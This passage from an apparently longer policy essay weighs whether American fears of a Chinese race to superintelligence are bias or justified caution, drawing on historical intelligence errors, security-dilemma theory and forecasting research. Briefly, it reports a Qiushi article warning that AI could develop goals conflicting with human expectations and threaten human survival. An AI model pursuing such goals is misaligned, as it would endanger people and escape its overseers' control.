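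They also don't suggest that Chinese leaders are indifferent to who wins. Yu calls AI a strategic question of whether China can seize the opportunities of a technological revolution. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the official transcript (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He also warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts told CNA (*Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*, 2026) that this drew on an old domestic story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Leaders who believe that story have a strong motive to compete. But Xi was speaking to foreign governments as well as his own, so the speech is better evidence of how he wants China to look than of what he plans.

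In November 2026 *Qiushi* went much further on the dangers. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflicted with what people expected and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article is good evidence that the idea of superintelligence has reached the Party's senior publications, but it did not call for slowing down, and some readers thought it expressed only the journal's view. Someone who takes superintelligence seriously might want to prevent it or to build it first.

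The timing makes the article harder to interpret. It appeared days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and China's short account of the meeting added few details. Party editors may have been preparing readers for an agreement, or trying to make China look responsible.

State media had carried similar warnings before. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. The newspaper added an editor's note that the views were not necessarily its own. The interview shows that scientists are allowed to say such things in public despite strict censorship, but it does not make their views government policy.

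### What Chinese companies want

Hawks have better evidence about companies. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this roadmap and more than $53 billion of planned investment to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

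The roadmap shows that the head of one of China's largest technology companies was willing to call superintelligence a goal, but it is much weaker evidence of a national race. Alibaba had planned the $53 billion as three years of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, much of which it would rent to customers. Companies that sell computing power benefit when people expect AI to need more of it. Critics of the hawkish tilt make the same point about American companies, and it would be inconsistent to treat Wu's ambitions as more sincere than theirs.

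DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is harder to dismiss because he was speaking in private. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting that May showed Liang was devoted to building AGI. He had investors to impress but no reason to perform for Washington. Moonshot also says AGI is its goal, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

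Experts disagree about how typical these companies are. Graylin thinks perhaps one or two Chinese laboratories share the American attitude to AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thought Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believed, and that this view made him an outlier. Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists and concluded that experts were becoming less certain that China was not pursuing AGI.

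A company can also want AGI without trying to reach superintelligence first. Chorzempa said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American solutions to alignment and security. A company with that plan is not trying to be first, though it might still build something dangerous soon after the winner. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. If Qian is right, an American who hears a Chinese scientist mention AGI may misunderstand what the scientist means. jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

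### Behaviour, and the problem of chips

Actions are usually better evidence than speeches. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies give their best models away. Graylin says Chinese officials rebuked DeepSeek for releasing such a good model, then let it continue when the rest of the world responded well. But openness may suit a country only while it is behind, because outside researchers help improve the models. If Chinese developers took the lead and stopped publishing, that would be a much more worrying sign.

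Spending is harder to interpret because China cannot buy all the chips it might want. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both industry constraints and government policy. A government might build few giant data centres because it doesn't care about superintelligence, or because it badly wants superintelligence but lacks the chips. The best test would be how China used a sudden increase in chip supply. If most of the new chips went to factories, hospitals and ordinary users, it would support the view that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. If most went to training one enormous model, officials should become more suspicious.

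A programme large enough to overtake the United States would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the construction of the Horinger data centre, from the clearing of the land in October 2023 to cars parked outside a finished building in 2026. But satellite images can't show what the chips inside are doing.

The evidence for a Chinese government-led race to AGI is still weak, but it is stronger than it was in 2024, when a member of the congressional commission told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. An official who was almost certain of this at the time was probably biased, unless he had secret evidence. But treating it as almost impossible now would mean ignoring what Chinese companies say about their own plans.

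### False alarms and misses in the past

Governments have made both kinds of mistake about earlier rivals, sometimes about the same one.

In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, the agencies had used photographs from a new spy satellite to cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. In October, a senior Pentagon official told the public that the United States was well ahead. The agencies then underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build later in the decade.

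**Iraq.** In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. In the autumn of 2004, American-led inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Analysts had some reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons again, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than Western agencies had thought.

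In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, overestimated Germany's bombers and trusted Adolf Hitler too much, and both mistakes made concessions more attractive. That September he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Hitler had just promised him that he wanted only the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, but six months later German troops occupied Prague. British planners had at first underestimated how fast the German air force would grow, then came to fear that it could devastate London at once. After the war, historians confirmed from German records that it was not equipped to do so in 1938.

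**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and many Western officials thought Soviet leaders had little reason to cheat because the weapons seemed to have little military use. American officials grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

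The Soviet programme is the most troubling of the four cases for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence, because the Soviet Union signed an agreement and broke it for almost 20 years. The case also supports inspections, and large AI data centres would for now be harder to disguise than laboratories that could pass for vaccine factories.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate of error

Two false alarms and two misses do not show that governments make the two mistakes equally often. A hawk could easily choose four misses, and a dove four false alarms. To find how often governments make each mistake, a researcher would need to count all of a government's assessments, including the many accurate ones that have been forgotten.

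Suppose that officials' assessments of their rivals included 80 false alarms and 20 missed threats, and that historians wrote about one in 20 of the false alarms but one in five of the missed threats, because invasions make better stories than wasted budgets. Readers would know of four of each. They might conclude that officials underestimated their rivals as often as they overestimated them, when false alarms were four times as common.

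The record is distorted in other ways too. A country that fails to foresee an attack learns of its mistake immediately, but one that overestimates a rival may find out only when the rival opens its archives. Some underestimates may never be discovered either. The West might have known much less about the Soviet biological weapons programme if Pasechnik had not defected. Precautions also make some cases impossible to classify. When a government arms against a rival that then does nothing, the rival may have been peaceful all along, or it may have been deterred.

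## Does suspicion make a rival more hostile?

A government that arms against a rival can create the danger it wanted to guard against, because the rival may notice the weapons, become afraid and arm in turn. The simple formula for the action threshold leaves out this effect, so it better fits a case like fire insurance, where buying protection does not make a fire more likely.

Suppose a hostile rival would do a country 100 units of harm, or 40 if the country had armed, and that arming costs the equivalent of 5 units. The chance that the rival is hostile starts at 20%.

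| | Arming does not affect the rival | Arming raises the chance of hostility to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 | 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 |
| **Hold back** | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

If arming doesn't affect the chance that the rival is hostile, arming is better whenever that chance is above about 8%, so a country facing a 20% chance does better to arm. If arming raises the chance from 20% to more than 37.5%, for example to 50%, the country does better to hold back. Officials therefore need to estimate both how likely the rival is to be hostile if they arm and how likely it is if they don't.

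This objection is weaker when the rival is probably hostile already. In the example, the expected loss from arming is at most 45, even if arming makes hostility certain. A government that puts the chance of hostility above 45% before arming should therefore arm, however the rival reacts.

### How defence comes to look like a threat

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why states struggle to protect themselves without alarming others. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone but burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid a coast or cut off a colony. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks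 the British were right that Germany built its fleet against them, but that British officials often forgot their own navy threatened German colonies and trade.

Hawkish AI policies differ in how much they threaten a rival. Better security at AI laboratories prevents theft without threatening anyone else. A crash programme to build superintelligence is more threatening, because a system that could defend American networks could probably also attack Chinese ones. The risk of provoking China is therefore a much stronger objection to the crash programme than to better security.

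Officials may not consider that both sides could hold back. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Someone who compares winning the AI race only with losing it similarly leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

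Other officials assume that a peaceful rival has no reason to worry. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that thought otherwise should remember the biblical saying "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of guilt.

A year later the United States made a similar mistake with China. During the Korean War, American-led United Nations forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. China had warned that it would intervene if any forces except South Korea's crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. American leaders did not intend to invade China, and Kahneman and Renshon cite Acheson's memoirs to show that he thought Chinese leaders must have known this. China sent almost 800,000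 troops and at one point drove the American and South Korean forces well south of Seoul.

Kahneman and Renshon blame the illusion of transparency. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in many historical examples, because American officials had heard the warnings before they advanced. It is harder to know whether reassurance would have kept China out. Chinese leaders might have fought to save a communist neighbour even if they had been sure the Americans would stop at the Yalu.

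Jervis argues that officials who do not understand the security dilemma think arming costs only money. They believe that when in doubt, they can "play it safe" by buying more weapons. In the example at the start of this section, the weapons cost 5, but the extra hostility adds a loss of 12 (0.3 × 40).

Better understanding would not prevent every spiral, though. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera notes that a state may knowingly take defensive measures that threaten others. An American official could understand exactly how a crash programme would look to Beijing and still think the United States needed one.

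### When an arms race makes sense

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) separates arms races that are a state's best option from those that are not. If a state can meet a real threat only by arming, then arming is the right policy, even if it provokes a war. A build-up that poorly matches the threat, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, makes the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely. An arms race therefore does not prove that either government made a mistake.

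The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* uses two nuclear examples to apply this idea to AI. During the supposed missile gap, the United States already had about ten times as many operational long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. It hurried to build more, which sooner created a world where a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Hitler decided against a crash programme for an atomic bomb in June 1942, but the Manhattan Project went ahead. It gave Soviet spies secrets to steal, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

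The article still concludes that American scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Racing can thus be reasonable on the available evidence even when the real threat doesn't justify it. The remedy is to keep checking whether the rival is racing, which may be harder with AI than with missiles. The article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

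The size of the possible loss also matters. Jervis argues that a state which could survive being cheated can wait for clearer evidence before it reacts. When American officials debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage think no state could survive being cheated, so they want to act on weaker signs of danger, which gives their rivals more reason to fear them.

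### Evidence from AI

There is little public evidence that China became more hostile in response to the American export controls on chips that began in October 2022, where an effect of American suspicion might show. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, warn that mistrust could lead to an escalatory spiral if one side overestimates the threat from the other. Their argument for cooperation is plausible, but they offer no evidence that a spiral has begun.

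The timing gives some reason to doubt that suspicion made China more hostile. China set out to lead the world in AI five years before the controls began. Four years after they began, President Trump said that Xi Jinping had agreed to joint guardrails.

Investment in Chinese chips is also ambiguous evidence of a spiral, because a company that loses its supplier will look for another whether or not it feels threatened. A new military or secret AI programme would be clearer evidence if Chinese officials privately justified it by pointing to American policy.

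The loosening of the controls in 2025 is no better as a test. Chinese leaders may have restricted the newly permitted chips because they had learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers, or because they had planned to replace those suppliers all along. They also had little reason to see the change as a gesture of trust, since the US government was taking a share of the revenue.

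In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and their technology companies. Doves can point to the sessions in which the runner-up attacked the leader. The facilitators also found that building up conventional forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams can see a rival's conventional forces growing, while a rival can often develop cyber weapons in secret.

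Hawks can point to teams that promised restraint and then cheated. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Facilitators then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial AI resources cheated. Good outcomes were most likely when teams recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and signed agreements with strict verification.

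The games are better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how often it would. The facilitators had helped design the game and relied partly on memory, and only 17 of the 43 games had standard written records. None of the in-person games took place in China. The rules let teams win by accumulating power, which created some of the rivalry. To find out whether suspicion causes hostility, researchers would need to vary how suspicious one team was and compare how the others responded.

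### Rivals who exploit restraint

Hawks reply that restraint can make a rival more hostile too. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for a course at MIT, compares two explanations of war that Jervis described. In the spiral model, a government punishes a rival to improve its behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions for the same purpose, but the rival takes them as weakness and demands more. The rival may then ignore a genuine warning and go far enough to start a war.

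If holding back raised the chance of hostility from 20% to 30%, while arming still raised it to 50%, the expected loss would be 30 from holding back and 25 from arming. The government should then arm, even though arming is more likely to make the rival hostile.

Some rivals have behaved this way. Jervis (2001) notes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that in 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would only lead to further demands. Jervis also writes that Stalin authorised North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. The Korean War supports both models, because a clearer threat might have prevented the invasion and clearer reassurance a few months later might have kept China out.

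Knowing about spirals can mislead officials. Jervis argued in his 1978 article that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with its borders. But Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, adds that the opponents of appeasement were also wrong, because they did not see that Hitler was the kind of rival whom only war, not concessions or threats, would stop.

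### Telling a frightened rival from a greedy one

The right policy depends on why a rival is arming. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state is harder to handle because of the security dilemma. Both kinds of state may build the same weapons, and Jervis argues in his article on the Cold War that behaviour alone rarely reveals the motive. If it did, states would recognise when they were in a security dilemma and try to deal with it.

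Whether a move looks aggressive or defensive can depend on how far back one traces the motive. When Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, he wanted to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which looks aggressive. But Jervis thinks he wanted that pressure mainly to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and to protect the East German government. Similarly, proof that Chinese leaders wanted an AI lead would not show whether they meant to dominate the United States or to avoid being dominated by it.

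The MIT handout suggests asking whether a rival wants more than it admits, whether its demands are legitimate, and whether it thinks they are. It also warns against giving a rival resources that would let it take more later. Large sales of advanced chips to China could be dangerous in this way, because China could use them to build better AI, which could then speed up its research.

A government can also test its rival. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model of how two states that distrust each other could do this, and Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

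| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Neither cooperates | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign state** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hostile state** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile, but not which the other is. In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign too. Kydd's solution is to have two rounds, with lower stakes in the first. If those stakes are too low, a hostile state will often cooperate to win trust and then cheat in the second round, and if they are too high, a benign state will not take the risk. In between, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so they can identify each other before the more important one.

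With these payoffs, if each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If each puts the chance at 5%, the first round must be worth between 10% and 11% as much. A suitable first step always exists in the model, but officials could hardly measure the value of an AI agreement that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round had moderate stakes. But they cooperated much less than the model predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation harder. This is discouraging for the United States and China, which begin with little trust.

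A vague joint statement about AI safety would reveal little about a rival's intentions, because a government determined to win could sign it and carry on. Shutting down every advanced AI project would be too large a first step. It might be better for each country to let inspectors into one major data centre, or to delay one large training run for a few months. If China cheated, the United States would learn something about its intentions without suffering a serious setback. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a frightened government might also refuse if it suspected that the inspectors were spies.

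Even an accurate test might not lead to an agreement. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both states would give up expansion in return for safety but nothing can make both feel safe at once. AI could produce one. If American officials feel safe only with a lead of a year or two, and Chinese officials feel safe only if the United States has no such lead, the two countries will keep competing even if each knows the other is merely afraid.

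## How researchers try to separate bias from sound caution

A rival's weapons rarely reveal why it built them, and an official's policies are no better a guide to her reasons. Rearranging the formula for the action threshold shows why. Guarding against a rival is worthwhile when the odds that it is hostile, multiplied by the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, come to more than 1. Suppose that two officials vote for a crash AI programme:

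| | Chance that the rival is hostile | Odds | Harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First official** | 10% | 1 to 9 | 19 | 2.1 |
| **Second official** | 70% | 7 to 3 | 1 | 2.3 |

We can tell from their votes only that both products are above 1. A great fear of hostility and a great fear of being wrong lead to the same policy, so either official could give either reason. In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that if nobody can assess probabilities rigorously, a leader can defend any decision as a good enough chance of achieving something important enough, and critics can never show that it was irrational.

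A long record of warnings helps a little in separating bias from caution. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, imagine two analysts who are equally good at telling unstable regimes from stable ones. One would accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the other would accept many misses to avoid a single false alarm. To add some numbers, the first might warn about 90% of the unstable regimes and 62% of the stable ones, while the second warned about 38% and 10%. If half of all regimes were unstable, both analysts would be right 64% of the time. Their records would show that they were equally skilled and that the first was much readier to warn, but not whether this was because she thought misses did more harm or because she thought instability was more common than it is.

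Criticism also changes how readily agencies warn of threats. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency is blamed for missing a threat, starts warning more often, gets a reputation for false alarms and then becomes reluctant to warn. Its analysts may not get any better at spotting threats during this cycle.

### Asking for the probability and the threshold separately

The simplest remedy is to ask each official how likely it is that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first, and how likely it would have to be before she supported an American crash programme. If she answers 10% and 5%, she is being cautious. If she answers 70% and 50%, her support depends on her high estimate, so it matters a great deal whether that estimate is right.

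A respondent has to answer in numbers because verbal estimates can be misread. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase later said that he had meant it as a warning and that the chiefs put the odds at about three in ten. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in its favour, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

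Decision-makers also need a threshold, the probability at which they would act. Fifty years later, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their answers ranged from 30% or 40%, from teams assigned to be sceptical, to 95%, from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit. Obama reportedly said that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". If a 25% chance was enough to justify a raid, the disagreement didn't matter because every estimate was higher than that, but if he needed 80%, the decision depended on which estimate he accepted.

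Keeping the two questions apart also makes it harder for analysts to hide political judgments in their estimates. Tetlock and Mellers write that liberals often suspect conservative analysts of having exaggerated the chance that Iraq had banned weapons, while conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes. They want analysts to supply only the probabilities and elected leaders to decide how much worse one error is than the other. A leader who found even a 1% chance of missing a threat intolerable, as one journalist said Vice President Dick Cheney did, could defend that view in public but should not press analysts to raise their estimates.

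The main weakness of this method is that people can choose their answers to fit a decision they have already made. An official who wants the programme can name a threshold below her estimate. Researchers can partly guard against this by also asking how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. If she says a miss would be twice as bad, her threshold should be about 33%, and she would have to explain why she had said 5%.

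An official's answers also can't show whether her estimate is accurate. If she says 70%, she may be biased, or she may know something that others don't.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

Researchers can sometimes detect skewed judgment without knowing the right answer by randomly varying one irrelevant detail and seeing whether people's judgments change. In the peace plan experiment, for example, Israelis read the same plan under different authors' names. Because chance determines which version each person reads, the groups should on average be equally worried about missing a real threat. Caution therefore can't explain a difference between their judgments if the detail really is irrelevant.

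That condition is hard to meet. An American official who trusts a British promise to limit AI training more than a Chinese one may have good reasons, and a broken Chinese promise might also do more harm. In a better experiment, researchers would tell every participant that experts from both governments had negotiated and approved the full text, and would vary only which government was said to have written the first draft. Asking participants to estimate the chance of cheating, as well as to vote, would show whether the drafter's identity had changed their estimates or only their willingness to take a risk.

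Suppose officials gave the same agreement a 60% chance of success when China had drafted it and an 85% chance when the United States had. At least one estimate must be wrong, but even a clean result would not show whether the officials were too suspicious of China, too trusting of their own side, or both.

The wording of a question can distort answers too. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman randomly gave national security officials one of two opposite versions of a question. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244 of them.

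A survey that asks only for the chance that China is racing will therefore probably get an answer that is somewhat too high. Suppose the average answer is 45%, and that other officials, asked for the chance that China is *not* racing, say 65%. The second answer implies a 35% chance of racing, so the midpoint, 40%, is a fairer summary of what the officials believe. Friedman calls this tendency a bias towards false positives, meaning a readiness to believe whatever statement is in the question. If the survey asked whether China was peaceful, the same bias would make officials too quick to accept that it was.

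### Scoring forecasts

To find out whether estimates are accurate, researchers have to compare them with what happened. Tetlock did this on a large scale for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. For almost 20 years he asked experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes, such as whether a government would gain or lose strength at the next election.

He scored them on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who gave every rival a 10% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated if 10% of them were, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which ones.

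On average, the experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, did worse than the foxes, who combine many smaller ones. Some defended themselves by saying "I made the right mistake", meaning better safe than sorry. This is the insurance argument applied to a forecast, and Tetlock tested it by adjusting the scores.

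A simple version of such an adjustment uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one in ten rivals is hostile, and that one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 50%.

| | Ordinary score | Score if errors about hostile rivals count 10 times as much |
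|---|---|---|
| **Says 10%** | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| **Says 50%** | 0.25 | 0.48 |

A less accurate forecaster can score higher once misses count for more than false alarms. If the hedgehogs had been accepting more of one error to avoid a worse one, adjusting the scores in this way should have made up for their lower accuracy. None of Tetlock's adjustments did, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book. Caring more about one kind of error therefore doesn't seem to explain why the hedgehogs did worse. But they held a wide range of political views, so the result is not evidence against hawks in particular.

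An adjusted score rewards people for exaggerating. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want agencies to judge analysts by a neutral score, and to offer weighted scores to political leaders who want to see what different priorities would imply.

Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds when events surprised them. Collins reports that foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. This is a useful test for AI policy because caution doesn't justify changing an estimate too little. After reassuring news, a cautious official can keep guarding against China if the danger is still above her threshold, but she should lower her estimate of the danger as much as someone who would trust China readily.

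Jeffrey Friedman's study is better evidence about the people who advise governments than Tetlock's, whose experts were mostly not officials. Friedman's covers 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgments, mostly about current facts. When they put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

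Overconfidence of this kind differs from a hawkish bias. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. An official who is 90% sure that China is racing may therefore be too alarmed, while one who puts the chance at 10% may be too relaxed. The problem also seems fairly easy to reduce. A random subset of the officials made noticeably better judgments because they had spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence.

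Friedman measured quick intuitions, and analysts with more time may behave differently. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

Scoring forecasts works only when there are many of them and the outcomes are clear. A prediction that China will use superintelligence to dominate the world has only one outcome to check, and a 90% forecast is not necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. Precautions may also prevent the event. Researchers can instead score predictions about chip production, model releases and new regulations, which they can check within a year or two. But someone who predicts Chinese chip production well might still misjudge what Chinese leaders would do with a decisive advantage.

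### Testing whether a record of errors fits any kind of caution

Economists face a similar problem. A forecaster who regularly predicts too little growth might be bad at her job, or her employer might lose more from forecasts that are too high than from ones that are too low. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer estimated how much worse one error would have to be than the other for the forecasts to make sense, then tested whether the forecasts were consistent with that difference.

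Suppose an analyst estimates how many AI chips China makes each month. She thinks that underestimating the number by any amount is four times as harmful as overestimating it by the same amount. She should therefore choose an estimate that has a 20% chance of being too low, because 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Her estimates will usually be too high, as they should be. But they should still be too low about 20% of the time, whatever the latest news was, because she has already taken that news into account.

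The second analyst treats reassuring news as a trick and barely lowers his estimates. The table shows how often the true number exceeded each analyst's estimate over 80 months. It also shows how much worse an underestimate would have to be than an overestimate to justify that record.

| | Cautious analyst | Biased analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **After alarming news** | 8 months of 40 | 8 months of 40 |
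| Weighting that would justify this | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| **After reassuring news** | 8 months of 40 | 2 months of 40 |
| Weighting that would justify this | 4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

A single weighting of underestimates against overestimates explains the cautious analyst's whole record. To justify the biased analyst's estimates, we would have to believe that underestimates became almost five times as harmful, relative to overestimates, whenever the news was good. It is much more likely that he ignored information he had.

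Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied a version of this test to 108 professional forecasters of American economic growth. They assumed that the harm from an error rose with the square of its size, and used information such as each forecaster's previous errors in place of alarming or reassuring news. Of the 108 forecasters, 90 predicted too little growth on average. When the test treated overpredictions and underpredictions as equally harmful, it rejected the rationality of 19 to 56 forecasters, depending on which information it included. When it allowed the harms to differ, most versions rejected about as many forecasters as chance alone would.

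Many forecasters' one-sided errors could be explained by assuming that they saw predicting too much growth as only about one and a half times as bad as predicting too little. This is a reason for critics of the hawkish tilt to be careful, because errors that all lean one way may look like bias and still be consistent with mild caution.

It isn't proof of caution, however, because the test often fails to detect bias in short records, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their forecasters had made only 20 predictions. Even with the 80 predictions in the example above, an analyst with stable weighting would by chance show a gap at least as large as the biased analyst's about 9% of the time.

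The test also misses constant exaggeration. An analyst who sincerely believed that China always made 30% more chips than the evidence suggested could have a stable record, and would look cautious. To detect his bias, researchers would need to ask how harmful he considered each kind of error and compare his answer with the weighting his record implied. Elliott and colleagues want researchers to collect such data about economists. They found a hint that circumstances affect this weighting. In a smaller sample of 33 forecasters, academics came closer to treating the two kinds of error equally than did forecasters in banking and industry, who presumably have more to lose from one of them.

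### Betrayal and bad luck

Someone may also refuse to trust a rival because betrayal hurts more than an equal loss from an accident. The economists Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed an experiment to measure this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004).

Bohnet and Zeckhauser offered participants in the Boston area a choice between a certain $10 and a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8. In one version, another participant decided the outcome, choosing either $15 for each of them or $22 for himself or herself and $8 for the first player. In a second version, a lottery decided between the same payments to both people. A third group faced the lottery without another player. The researchers asked everyone for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the risk.

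A player who is too wary loses $5, and one who is too trusting loses $2. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore have an action threshold of 5 / (5 + 2), or 71%, and would play safe only if the chance of ending up with $8 was higher than that.

| | Lowest acceptable chance of $15 | Action threshold (chance of $8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting only average winnings** | 29% | 71% |
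| **Lottery, one player** | 37% | 63% |
| **Lottery, two players** | 32% | 68% |
| **Other player decides** | 54% | 46% |

The last two rows involve the same sums of money for the same two people, so the 22-point difference should come from having a person, rather than a lottery, decide. Pessimism about strangers shouldn't explain the difference, because participants named the odds they would accept and didn't have to guess the odds they faced.

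*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across the six countries combined, people wanted the chance of a good outcome to be 15 percentage points higher when trusting a person than when trusting a lottery. The gap in China was 9 points and not statistically significant, but the Chinese sample was small, so it would be rash to conclude that Chinese people mind betrayal less.

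*Group identity and betrayal* (2022) found that people in its experiments were no more averse to betrayal by members of another group than by members of their own. This is some evidence against the idea that Americans would mind betrayal more from a foreign rival. But the groups were randomly assigned and only months old, so they were very different from rival states.

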